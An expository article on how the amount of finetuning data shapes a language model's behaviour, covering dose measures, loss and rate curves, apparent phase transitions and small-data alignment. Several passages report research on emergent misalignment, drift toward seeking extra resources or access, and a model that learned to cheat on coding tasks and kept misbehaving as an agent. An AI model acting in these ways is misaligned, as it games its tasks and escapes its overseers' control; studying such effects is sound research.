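# How the amount of finetuning data changes a language model's behaviour, and how long the change lasts

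## What counts as the dose and what counts as the response?

Finetuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant or to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers sometimes use it to produce bad behaviour so that they can study it. Published amounts range from fewer than 100 examples, in a 2021 experiment at OpenAI, to the million or so prompts that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggests for preparing a general assistant for its later training.

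The terms "dose" and "response" come from pharmacology. Here, the dose is the amount of training, and the response is the measured change in behaviour, usually the share of test prompts on which the behaviour appears. Researchers measure both in several ways, and experiments sometimes seem to contradict each other only because of these differences.

### The training terms

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its weights, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Pretraining sets the weights by training the model to predict the next token in a corpus that can hold tens of trillions of tokens, and finetuning continues training from those weights.

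In supervised finetuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce given responses token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Training of either kind works by lowering a number called the loss. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side:

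$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\beta}[\log \pi(y \mid x)], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{RL} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The responses come from an outside source $\pi_\beta$ in SFT and from the model itself in RL. The advantage $A$ is positive for responses that score better than the model's other attempts at the same prompt and negative for worse ones. Lambert notes that the SFT loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers normally mask the prompt so that only the response tokens contribute to the loss.

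Training software works through the dataset in batches. For each batch, it computes the direction in which a small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, and moves the weights that way. Each update is called a gradient step. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, and an epoch is one full pass over the dataset. SFT usually takes smaller steps than pretraining. For example, the open model OLMo 2 had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

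Many experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead of updating every weight. LoRA keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed, trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and adds their scaled product to $W$: $W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. The rank $r$ sets how thin $B$ and $A$ are, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant.

### Counting the dose

Most papers report the number of examples. The number of gradient steps follows from it only if the reader also knows the epochs and the batch size:

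$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}$$

With 8,000 examples, 3 epochs and batches of 32, the model sees 24,000 presentations and takes 750 steps. The sum is seldom quite so tidy in real runs. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports 4,567 training segments, 3 epochs, batches of 64 and 216 steps, where plain division gives 214; the difference fits a partly filled batch at the end of each epoch. Changing the other two settings matters far more than rounding:

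| Examples | Epochs | Batch size | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1 | 64 | 125 |
| 8,000 | 3 | 32 | 750 |
| 8,000 | 3 | 8 | 3,000 |

All three runs are "finetuning on 8,000 examples", but the last takes 24 times as many steps as the first. The number of steps can also vary widely when the number of epochs is fixed. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models for one epoch on 5,000 examples with batch sizes from 8 to 64, so the number of steps ranged from 625 down to about 79. The smaller batches reached lower loss. Steps are not a consistent unit of dose either, because a step on a batch of 64 averages over eight times as many examples as a step on a batch of 8 and so follows a less noisy direction.

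A third way to measure the dose is in tokens. The four datasets in that experiment, all from customers of the AI company Baseten, differed by a factor of 18 to 23 in response tokens per example, so a thousand examples of one kind contained about as much trained text as twenty thousand of another. Only text that enters the loss counts towards the dose. *ScienceIDE* masks instructions, tool output and any of the model's actions flagged as failed, so the size of a data file can overstate the dose considerably.

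The last refinement is to weight each step by its learning rate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, define "intrinsic time" as the running sum of learning rates, $t_k = \sum_{i<k} \eta_i$. At a constant rate of 10⁻⁵, 750 steps add up to 0.0075, as do 75 steps at 10⁻⁴. If the rate instead declines steadily from 10⁻⁵ to zero over the 750 steps, the sum is half as large. Adam, a common training algorithm, moves each weight by about the learning rate at every step, so with Adam the sum is roughly the furthest any weight could travel if every step went in the same direction.

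Equal sums still do not make equal runs. In the formula of Li and colleagues the error after $k$ steps is, up to constants,

$$S(t_k) + \sum_{j<k} K(t_k - t_j)\,\eta_j^2$$

The first term is what the model has learned so far. The second is random noise from individual batches. Each step adds noise in proportion to the square of the learning rate, and this noise fades as training continues. The 75 large steps add ten times as much noise as the 750 small ones. Larger batches reduce the noise, according to *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025), the source of the formula. The paper derives the formula for a simple regression model trained with plain gradient descent. The formula also describes the loss curves of language-model pretraining, but applying it to finetuning is an extrapolation.

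Some doses can't be converted to a common unit. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times that for full finetuning, and O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33 in their sweeps, so a sum of learning rates from one method means little for the other. RL doses are even harder to convert. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or 5.3 million attempts. Thinking Machines argues that each attempt supplies roughly one bit of information, because the model gets back only a single score, while an SFT example supplies an amount that grows with its length. This argument concerns an upper bound and covers only the common "policy gradient" family of RL methods, but it is reason enough not to put RL attempts and SFT examples on one axis.

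### Measuring the response

The response is easiest to measure as loss on held-out data, meaning examples of the same kind that were left out of training. This loss varies smoothly and needs no judge, but it reflects only how much probability the model gives to one reference text. When O'Neill and colleagues trained models on 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs, held-out loss was lowest at around two epochs in every run and then rose, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. Meanwhile, the scores that a judge model gave to the finetuned models' own answers held steady or rose. This is probably because a model can become overconfident in one phrasing, which sharply raises its loss on the reference text, and still write good answers. Loss is a better guide for comparing runs that share a model, dataset and method. Among those runs, lower loss generally went with higher judge scores.

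Most work on alignment reports the rate of a behaviour instead. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, write it as

$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y} \mathbb{1}[(x,y) \in \mathcal{A}]\; \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

which is the probability, averaged over prompts, that the model's response falls in the set $\mathcal{A}$ of responses showing the behaviour. In practice researchers sample responses and have a judge sort them. Their analysis also shows why a flat rate need not mean that training has stopped doing anything. To first order, a given push on the model's next-token scores changes the rate in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current probability of the behaviour. That factor is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. Other things equal, the same push moves the measured rate some 25 times less near the top.

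A rate also needs a baseline and an error bar. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, finetuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. His main baseline was a model given the same amount of training on correct answers only, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of finetuning itself. He also sampled every model twice. The two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points on his main test, so sampling noise alone could produce a reported shift of 2 points.

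The measured response also depends on the choice of prompts. Kaplan tested his models on held-out medical questions, which resemble the training data, and on questions about whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needs. The second set is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the training examples. The rate of a behaviour on out-of-distribution prompts is usually the one that matters for safety, and it can be higher or lower than the rate on familiar prompts. Kaplan recounts a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. After safety training on chat-style prompts, the model did well on chat tests but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

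In Kaplan's own data, turning step-by-step reasoning on or off had as large an effect. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, the version trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the baseline on the resource questions. With reasoning off, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 points less often.

KL divergence sidesteps the choice of a behaviour. It measures how far the finetuned model's output probabilities $\pi$ have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_0$:

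$$KL(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

KL divergence measures how far the finetuned model's output distribution has moved from the original model's, and is zero when the two agree everywhere. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models trained by SFT and by RL could do equally well on a new task but differ greatly in their KL from the original model, and that KL measured on the new task predicted how much they forgot of other tasks. A curve fitted to KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image problem and 71% in language models. The link looks weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which found a correlation of 0.52 (about 27% of the variation, assuming a linear fit) and cases where a larger KL went with less forgetting. KL is useful for measuring how much a model has changed overall, but it doesn't show whether the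 change was an improvement.

How far finetuning moves a model also depends on the prompt. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) computes finetuning's contribution to a single answer by subtracting, at each layer, what the pretrained model's layer would have output. The contribution was much lower on ordinary web text than on chat prompts.

All of these are measured when finetuning ends, so they can miss what remains after later training, which has to be measured separately. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that training on repeated solutions can leave a reasoning model fragile in a way that shows only when the model is finetuned again. In one of its mathematics tests, a single further epoch broke one model and left another within 0.2 points of the comparison model. Huang and colleagues trained a behaviour in, trained it out until its rate was back near the starting level,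 and then trained it in again. The behaviour returned faster when the first round had been longer, so the earlier dose had a lasting effect that the rate did not show.

### What the comparison with pharmacology offers

Pharmacologists describe a dose–response curve with a few quantities that also apply well to finetuning. The threshold is the smallest dose with a detectable effect. The half-maximal dose produces half of the largest effect, and the ceiling is the dose beyond which more of the drug adds nothing. Side effects have their own curves, which often keep rising after the benefit has levelled off.

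Kaplan's results illustrate these terms and show that their values depend on how the models are tested. He defines the dose as the share of the 6,000 answers that are harmful. With reasoning off, the shift on the resource questions was 5 points at a 25% share, 15 at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%. By interpolation, a share of about 60% produces half of the largest effect. With reasoning on, there was no detectable shift up to a 75% share, the shift was 9 points at 90%, and it topped out at 12 to 14. The same set of finetuned models therefore has two thresholds, two half-maximal doses and two ceilings. The threshold also depends on the precision of the test. With reasoning off, the smallest shift Kaplan's questions could reliably detect at the 25% share was 8 points, which is larger than the 5-point shift he measured there.

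A ceiling can come from the choice of cut-off. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) counted a reply as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale. With 100 training examples, over 90% of replies passed in most configurations, which left little room for further examples to show an effect. A stricter cut-off could have left much more room.

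The comparison fails more seriously on the dose side, because training examples, unlike milligrams of a drug, are interchangeable only in special cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a case where they nearly were. Five finetuning runs, each on a different sample from the same pool of synthetic documents, ended within 4 points of each other. Examples from different datasets are not interchangeable. Tripling the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000 cut held-out loss by about 20% on one of the Baseten datasets and about 8% on another.

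The order in which a model sees its training data also matters. In a small synthetic language task, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) found that models pretrained with different curricula followed the finetuned rule to different degrees. A patient's history can also alter a drug's effect, but the body clears most drugs within days, while a model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again.

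## What shape does the curve of behaviour against training data take?

In the same finetuning run, held-out loss usually falls fastest at the start and then levels off, while the rate of an initially rare behaviour may barely change at first, then rise quickly, then slowly approach its maximum. Both curves come from the same output probabilities, and a little algebra explains why their shapes differ.

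### Loss against the number of examples

Finetuning studies often describe loss with a power law. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses $L(D) \approx C D^{-\beta} + E$, where $D$ is the size of the dataset, $E$ is the loss that no amount of data would remove, and $C$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. Under this law, each doubling of the data cuts the removable part of the loss, $L - E$, by the same fraction.

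In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that this rule does not hold for small datasets. They finetuned 30 open models with between 100 million and 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and T5, on English–Chinese translation, paragraph summarisation and FLAN, a collection of instruction-following tasks. The training sets ranged from 200 to 1,638,400 examples, each twice the size of the last. At each size they trained three times and searched for the best learning rate and batch size, so each point on their curves is roughly the lowest loss a model could reach with that much data. On logarithmic axes, the loss was nearly flat at first, then bent downwards, and then followed the straight line of a power law. Earlier studies had missed the flat part because their smallest datasets held around 100,000 examples.

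Their "rectified" law adds one term to the denominator:

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

Lin and colleagues call $D_l$ the pre-learned data size. It represents what the model already knows about the task from pretraining, measured as if that knowledge came from finetuning examples. While $D^\beta$ is much smaller than $D_l$, new examples add little to that knowledge and the loss stays close to its starting value, $B/D_l + E$. Once $D^\beta$ is much larger than $D_l$, the formula approaches the ordinary power law. The removable loss has halved after $D_l^{1/\beta}$ examples, when $D^\beta = D_l$.

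Suppose, purely for illustration, that $\beta = 0.5$ and $D_l = 50$. The halfway point is then 2,500 examples, and the removable loss falls as follows:

| Examples | Removable loss remaining | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 200 | 78% | 22% |
| 800 | 64% | 18% |
| 3,200 | 47% | 27% |
| 12,800 | 31% | 35% |
| 51,200 | 18% | 41% |

From 200 examples on, each row has four times as much data as the one before, and the falls in removable loss grow towards the 50% that a pure power law would give. The early phase is flat in the sense that multiplying the dataset has less effect there than it does later. The first examples still reduce the loss most per example, since the first 200 remove 22 points of the removable loss and the next 600 remove only 14. Papers that report a steep early fall in loss and papers that report a flat early phase may therefore be describing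 the same curve on different axes.

A large $D_l$ also makes a well-prepared model look slow to learn. If $D_l$ were 200 instead of 50, with everything else the same, the model would need 40,000 examples instead of 2,500 to reach the halfway point, but it would start with only a quarter as much removable loss.

The rectified law fitted the measured losses with an average error of 0.007 on a logarithmic scale, against 0.036 for the older law. Both have four fitted constants, so the improvement does not come from extra flexibility. The fit is stronger evidence for the formula's shape than for the interpretation of $D_l$, which Lin and colleagues infer from the curve rather than measure separately. They also fit the law to each model separately, so it has no term for model size. Later work has not settled on one version. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) adopts the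 rectified law, while the data-mixing study keeps the plain one.

A small pilot in the flat phase can underestimate how much a large run will reduce the loss. In the example above, extending the trend between 200 and 800 examples would predict that 35% of the removable loss remains at 51,200 examples, about twice the true figure. Lin and colleagues guard against this by starting from the largest subset their budget allows and halving it repeatedly. They stop when the losses leave the straight line, and extrapolate only from the points on it.

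### From loss to the rate of a behaviour

Huang and colleagues derive the factor $p(1-p)$ from the way training changes the model's scores. This factor makes a rate near 0% or 100% hard to move. The simplest version of the derivation has one prompt and single-token answers. The model gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $\pi_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Let $q$ be the distribution of answers in the training data.

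The slope of the SFT loss with respect to the scores is $\pi - q$. Training therefore raises the score of any token that is more common in the data than in the model's output. Scores aren't free to move independently, however, because they all depend on the same weights. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes them by

$$\Delta z = \eta K (q - \pi)$$

The matrix $K$, known as the kernel, records how much a push on one score also moves the others. To first order, the softmax converts the change in scores into a change in probabilities:

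$$\Delta \pi = \left(\mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top\right) \Delta z$$

The probability $p$ of the wanted behaviour is the sum of $\pi_i$ over all tokens that count as showing it. Write $\pi^+$ for the model's distribution over tokens given that the answer shows the behaviour, and $\pi^-$ for its distribution given that it doesn't. Adding up the changes for the tokens that show the behaviour gives

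$$\Delta p = p(1-p)\,(\pi^+ - \pi^-)^\top \Delta z$$

The last part measures whether training raises the scores of the right tokens, and the factor $p(1-p)$ scales the result. This factor is small when $p$ is near 0 because raising a token's score multiplies its probability, and a tiny number multiplied is still tiny. It is also small when $p$ is near 1, because little probability is left to take from other answers.

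For longer responses, Huang and colleagues apply the same step at every token position. At each position, $p$ is the probability that the finished response will show the behaviour, given the text so far, and they weight the position by the probability that the model reaches it. They also apply the factor $p(1-p)$ to each prompt before averaging. For example, if a model always refuses half of the test prompts and never refuses the other half, $p(1-p)$ is zero on every prompt. To first order, a small change in the scores then leaves the refusal rate the same, even though the average rate is 50%, where the curve would appear most sensitive.

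### A worked example with two outcomes

The formula gives concrete numbers once the output is cut down to two possibilities, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. This is a simplification for illustration and not a result that Huang and colleagues report. It assumes that every training example shows the behaviour, that the test prompt is the training prompt, and that training uses plain gradient descent in very small steps at a constant learning rate. It also takes $K$ to be the identity matrix, so that a push on one score leaves the other alone. In that case $q - \pi$ is $(1-p)$ for the wanted outcome and $-(1-p)$ for the other, and

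$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\eta\, p(1-p)^2$$

where $t$ counts steps. Two of the three factors come from the softmax. The additional $(1-p)$ appears because the training signal itself fades as the model's output approaches the data. Integrating gives the training needed to get from one rate to another:

$$2\eta t = \left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p}\right]_{p_0}^{p_1}$$

The table shows a behaviour that starts at 2%. The last column gives the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which in this model equal the difference between the two scores.

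| Rate of the behaviour | Training since 2%, in units of $2\eta t$ | Loss, $-\ln p$ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 3.91 | −3.9 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 2.30 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% | 15.1 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 107 | 0.01 | 4.6 |

Going from 2% to 50% takes about 4.9 units of training, from 50% to 90% about 10.2, and from 90% to 99% about 92. Late in training, the share of failures is roughly $1/(2\eta t)$, so each tenfold cut in failures takes about ten times as much training as the previous one.

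The loss column shows that equal drops in loss can come with very different rises in the rate of the behaviour. The first 1.8 units of training lower the loss by 1.61 and raise the rate by only 8 points. The next 3.1 units lower the loss by another 1.61 and raise the rate by 40 points. In this model the loss falls at a speed of $2\eta(1-p)^2$, which is greatest when the behaviour is rarest, whereas the rate rises fastest at $p = 1/3$. If the model already shows the behaviour in more than a third of its responses, each step of training raises the rate by less than the step before.

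Some stretches of the curve carry over to real finetuning better than others. The slow start depends only on the softmax, so it should hold fairly generally for rare behaviours. The last stretch takes so much training because the training signal fades. If the signal changed the scores at a constant rate, the equation would be $dp/dt = c\,p(1-p)$, and the three stretches would take 3.9, 2.2 and 2.4 in units of $ct$. Adam's steps shrink less than the gradients do, which partly offsets the fading, so most real runs probably fall between the two cases.

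The kernel is a bigger unknown. In a real model, a push on one prompt also affects others, and the units above can't be converted into a number of examples without knowing by how much. Huang and colleagues assume that the relative pattern of these interactions stays about the same during finetuning. They cite supporting evidence from short runs that updated all the weights of base models, but leave open whether the assumption holds at industrial scale. The same equation also describes training away from the behaviour (see the discussion of reversal).

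### Abrupt changes

In some experiments, a behaviour reportedly appears suddenly during training. Researchers often call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing, but use the term loosely. Lin and colleagues apply it to the bend in their loss curve, though their own formula gives a smooth curve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, uses it for any qualitative shift, discontinuous or not.

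A smooth change can look sudden if the test has a cut-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, writes a pass/fail result as $A_s = P(Z_s > \tau)$, the probability that an underlying score $Z$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ for a model at scale $s$. Suppose a judge scores responses from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and a researcher counts those below 30 as misaligned. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and training lowers their average from 60 to 50, 40, 30 and then 20, the misalignment rate rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. The average falls by 10 points at each step, but the misalignment rate rises by about 2 percentage points in the first step and 34 in each of the last two.

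Tests that require a whole answer to be correct behave similarly. If a model gets each token of a 20-token answer right independently with probability 0.90, it gets the whole answer right 12% of the time, compared with 82% at 0.99 per token. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many sudden gains in larger models arise this way. The jumps disappeared when they replaced accuracy with smooth measures such as token probability, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Such a jump can still matter in practice. An agent either deletes a user's files or leaves them alone, and the rate of deletions could go from 2% to 50% within a short stretch of training even if the underlying scores change steadily.

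Much of the evidence about jumps during finetuning concerns emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) finetuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to write insecure code and tested it every 10 steps on unrelated questions. They recorded the share of sampled answers that a judge scored below 30 and, when the test offered a harmful and a harmless option, the log-probability the model gave to the harmful one.

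The log-probabilities changed quickly at first, both in the models trained on insecure code and in controls trained on secure code. After about 40 steps the groups separated, and the probability of the harmful option kept rising steadily in the insecure group but levelled off or fell in the controls. The steady rise in log-probability fits better with a gradual change that becomes visible once the behaviour is common enough to show up in samples, though the paper's supplement calls emergent misalignment a "distinct category of phase-transition". The main curves are also averages over five random seeds, which can blur jumps that happen at slightly different times.

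Turner and colleagues (2025) found evidence for a sharper change. They induced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which confines each trained update to a single direction, and reported that the adapter changed suddenly when the behaviour changed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6,000 pairs of risky and safe financial advice. To look for a sudden turn, they compared the adapter's position at each step with its positions five steps before and after. The misalignment appeared again. The adapter turned sharply at around step 200 of the first training phase, but the turn did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and it did not recur when they trained on the risky advice a second time.

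In the same experiments, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. But Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, most of the apparent speed disappeared. So an abrupt change in behaviour can come from an unnoticed feature of the data as well as from a cut-off. Their study covers one model family and eight test questions, so it weakens the case for a general phase transition in emergent misalignment but does not rule one out.

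In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) trained small models to complete ten sentences in which the right word had a close synonym, such as "longing" and "yearning", and took measurements after every gradient step. In a model with 360 million parameters, the probability of "longing" barely rose for several steps, then jumped from about 0.5 to 0.95 in a single step. During that step, their measure of the gap between the two words' scores changed by only 0.009. They conclude that the model changed smoothly and that the softmax created the jump.

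That conclusion doesn't follow from these numbers. The softmax factor $p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.25, so a change of 0.009 in the log-odds can move a probability by about 0.002 at most. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.95 requires a log-odds increase of 2.9. The measured gap uses word vectors scaled to unit length, which leaves out part of the real score, as Prakash and Dontabhaktuni note. The real scores must have jumped too. In some models the jumps persisted under LoRA, which left the word vectors fixed, so movement of those vectors can't be the cause.

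Prakash and Dontabhaktuni also show that the size of each training step affects the shape of the curve. The word "purpose" rose gradually at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and jumped at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Switching from full finetuning to LoRA at the same learning rate removed every sharp jump in two models. In a third, Llama-3.2-1B, all ten sentences still jumped, and they have no explanation for the difference.

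Better evidence for jumps in the model itself comes from pretraining. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous measures, such as the probability of the correct answer, and still found a tipping point once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that word length, vocabulary and two statistical measures of a small model's generated text all changed between steps 230 and 250 in each of five random seeds, which a cut-off in a single test could not explain.

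*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that certain abilities appear abruptly, and at unpredictable times, when a model learns which earlier tokens to attend to for the task. It used ten random seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A pretrained model already has many of these attention patterns, so finetuning may produce fewer jumps of this kind, but none of these studies tests that.

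Random seeds can also change the apparent shape of the curve. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on tasks such as addition and found that their results clustered into a high group and a low group. A researcher who trains one model at each size may see a sudden jump if two neighbouring models happen to fall into different groups, and a smooth curve if they fall into the same one.

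A researcher can find the source of a jump by testing closely spaced checkpoints with both a pass/fail measure and a continuous one. If the log-odds of the behaviour rise steadily while the pass/fail results jump, the jump comes from the pass/fail measure. If the log-odds jump too, repeating the run with smaller steps shows whether step size was responsible, and plotting each seed separately shows whether the jump is reproducible. A good continuous measure of alignment is hard to find. Rao and colleagues argue that none exists, because judges give coarse scores and toxicity classifiers are poorly calibrated. The log-probabilities that Betley and colleagues used are a partial solution, but a model's choice between two prepared options may not reflect what it would write unprompted.

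### Saturation and the ceiling of the test

When a behaviour rate stops rising, training may have stopped changing the behaviour, which is true saturation, or the rate may be too close to 100% for the test to detect further change. Log-odds help to distinguish the two. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the log-odds by 2.3, slightly more than moving from 50% to 90%, but raises the rate by less than one percentage point. In 200 test responses, a researcher would expect two failures at 99% and none or one at 99.9%, and that difference is too small to detect. Harder prompts and many more samples can show whether the model is still improving.

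A test in Prakash and Dontabhaktuni's experiment reached its ceiling before training ended. In a ten-epoch LoRA run, the right word ranked first in every sentence by epoch 7, so the ranking could not improve further. The loss still fell by another 8 to 12% over the remaining epochs as the model became more confident.

Benchmarks with a maximum score have the same limitation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits accuracy on each benchmark as an S-shaped function of the model's loss on that benchmark, and the curve flattens while loss is still improving. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), any bounded score can be expected to flatten this way, even if the underlying capability grows steadily with the logarithm of computing power. Loss can therefore reveal progress that accuracy misses, but only if it is measured on the right task. In pretraining,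 *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) found that general loss predicted later accuracy less well than measures tailored to the task. In finetuning, held-out loss can also rise from overconfidence alone, as it did for O'Neill and colleagues, so the log-odds of the behaviour itself are usually a safer guide.

An average rate that levels off well below 100% can reflect a ceiling in the test rather than true saturation. If the rate stops at 50% because the model always shows the behaviour on half the prompts and never on the rest, every prompt is at the test's limit of 0% or 100%, which is visible only in the rates for individual prompts.

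Saturation can also be specific to one way of adding training. When Betley and colleagues continued training on the insecure code past the first epoch, the log-probability of the harmful option levelled off. Log-probability has no ceiling until the probability approaches 1, so this may well be real saturation. But the later epochs only repeated the same examples, so the result is weak evidence about what new examples would have done.

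The learning-rate schedule can produce a plateau too. Many finetuning runs lower the learning rate towards zero, so their curves flatten near the end whether or not the model has more to learn. Plotting the results of separate runs on datasets of different sizes, where each run has its own complete schedule, avoids this problem.

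## How few examples are enough, and for what kind of change?

A hundred examples can be enough to change a model's tone, but making it believe one false claim can take thousands of documents. A common explanation is that finetuning easily brings out what a model has already learned, but teaching it something new is hard. The evidence partly supports this, but experiments on tone and on facts also differ in how much the model has to learn and in how researchers test it.

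### Tone and values

*Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* finetuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and found that 100 examples were enough to teach it a conversational tone. With 100 examples, training ran for five epochs in batches of 32, or about 16 gradient steps. Before finetuning, the model failed to adopt the tone even when prompted to. Gains were small beyond 1,000 examples, but the pass mark was lenient, so scores had little room to rise.

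*Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* (Zhang and Wu, 2024) compares how fast models learn style and facts. Zhang and Wu finetuned GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA 2 models on up to a million biomedical abstracts. They used ChatGPT to rewrite test passages so that only the topic, the style or the facts changed. The difference in loss between two versions of a passage measures how much more probable one is than the other under the model. At the start of a text, the models developed a strong preference for academic style and biomedical topics within 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. Their preference for true statements over false ones grew more slowly. Training just 0.02% of the weights of LLaMA 2 7B was enough for style and topic, but training so few weights limited how well the model learned facts once the dataset was large.

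OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) gave early evidence that a small dataset could also change the values a model expresses. The dataset had 80 question-and-answer pairs, each 40 to 340 words long, on eight sensitive topics such as violence, health and politics. OpenAI used it to finetune versions of GPT-3 with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. For each size, human raters scored 120 outputs from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the intended position. The finetuned models scored higher than both the originals and control models trained on a similar amount of text in a similar style, so the question-and-answer format alone is unlikely to have caused the improvement. However, OpenAI tested only 40 prompts, on the same eight topics, and revised the dataset in response to test results, so the models might do less well on new prompts.

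### Following instructions

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to turn a pretrained model, LLaMA 65B, into a general assistant with 1,000 examples. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing dataset. They tested a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs, after roughly 160 to 310 gradient steps. On 300 test prompts, human raters found the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as those of Google's Bard in 58%. Raters also tended to prefer its answers to those of LLaMA 65B finetuned on 52,000 examples. More data helped little unless the prompts also became more varied.

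Zhou and colleagues took these results as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use when answering people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* soon added support. At most positions in a text, pretrained models and their aligned versions predicted almost the same next tokens, and most of the differences involved stylistic words. But a single token, such as the first word of a refusal, can determine the rest of an answer, so changing a small share of tokens can still change behaviour a lot.

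Critics questioned the LIMA results almost immediately. A 2023 forum post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, pointed out that the 43% included ties. LIMA won only 18% of its comparisons with GPT-4 and lost 57%. The post also criticized Zhou and colleagues for not testing the model on any standard benchmark.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used benchmarks to test Llama and Mistral models finetuned for three epochs on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step question answering. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly in proportion to $D^{1/b}$ for some constant $b$. If $b$ were 10, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by about 1.26. This relationship can't hold indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but accuracy didn't plateau early in the range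 they tested.

They also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. A direct comparison used Llama-3 8B, finetuned either on the 1,000 LIMA examples or on 1,000 examples of the task itself:

| Training data | Maths accuracy | Judge preferred it on maths | Multi-step question accuracy | Judge preferred it on multi-step questions |
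|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 LIMA examples | 14.7% | 84.4% | 21% | 20% |
| 1,000 task examples | 46.5% | 0.24% | 36% | 57% |

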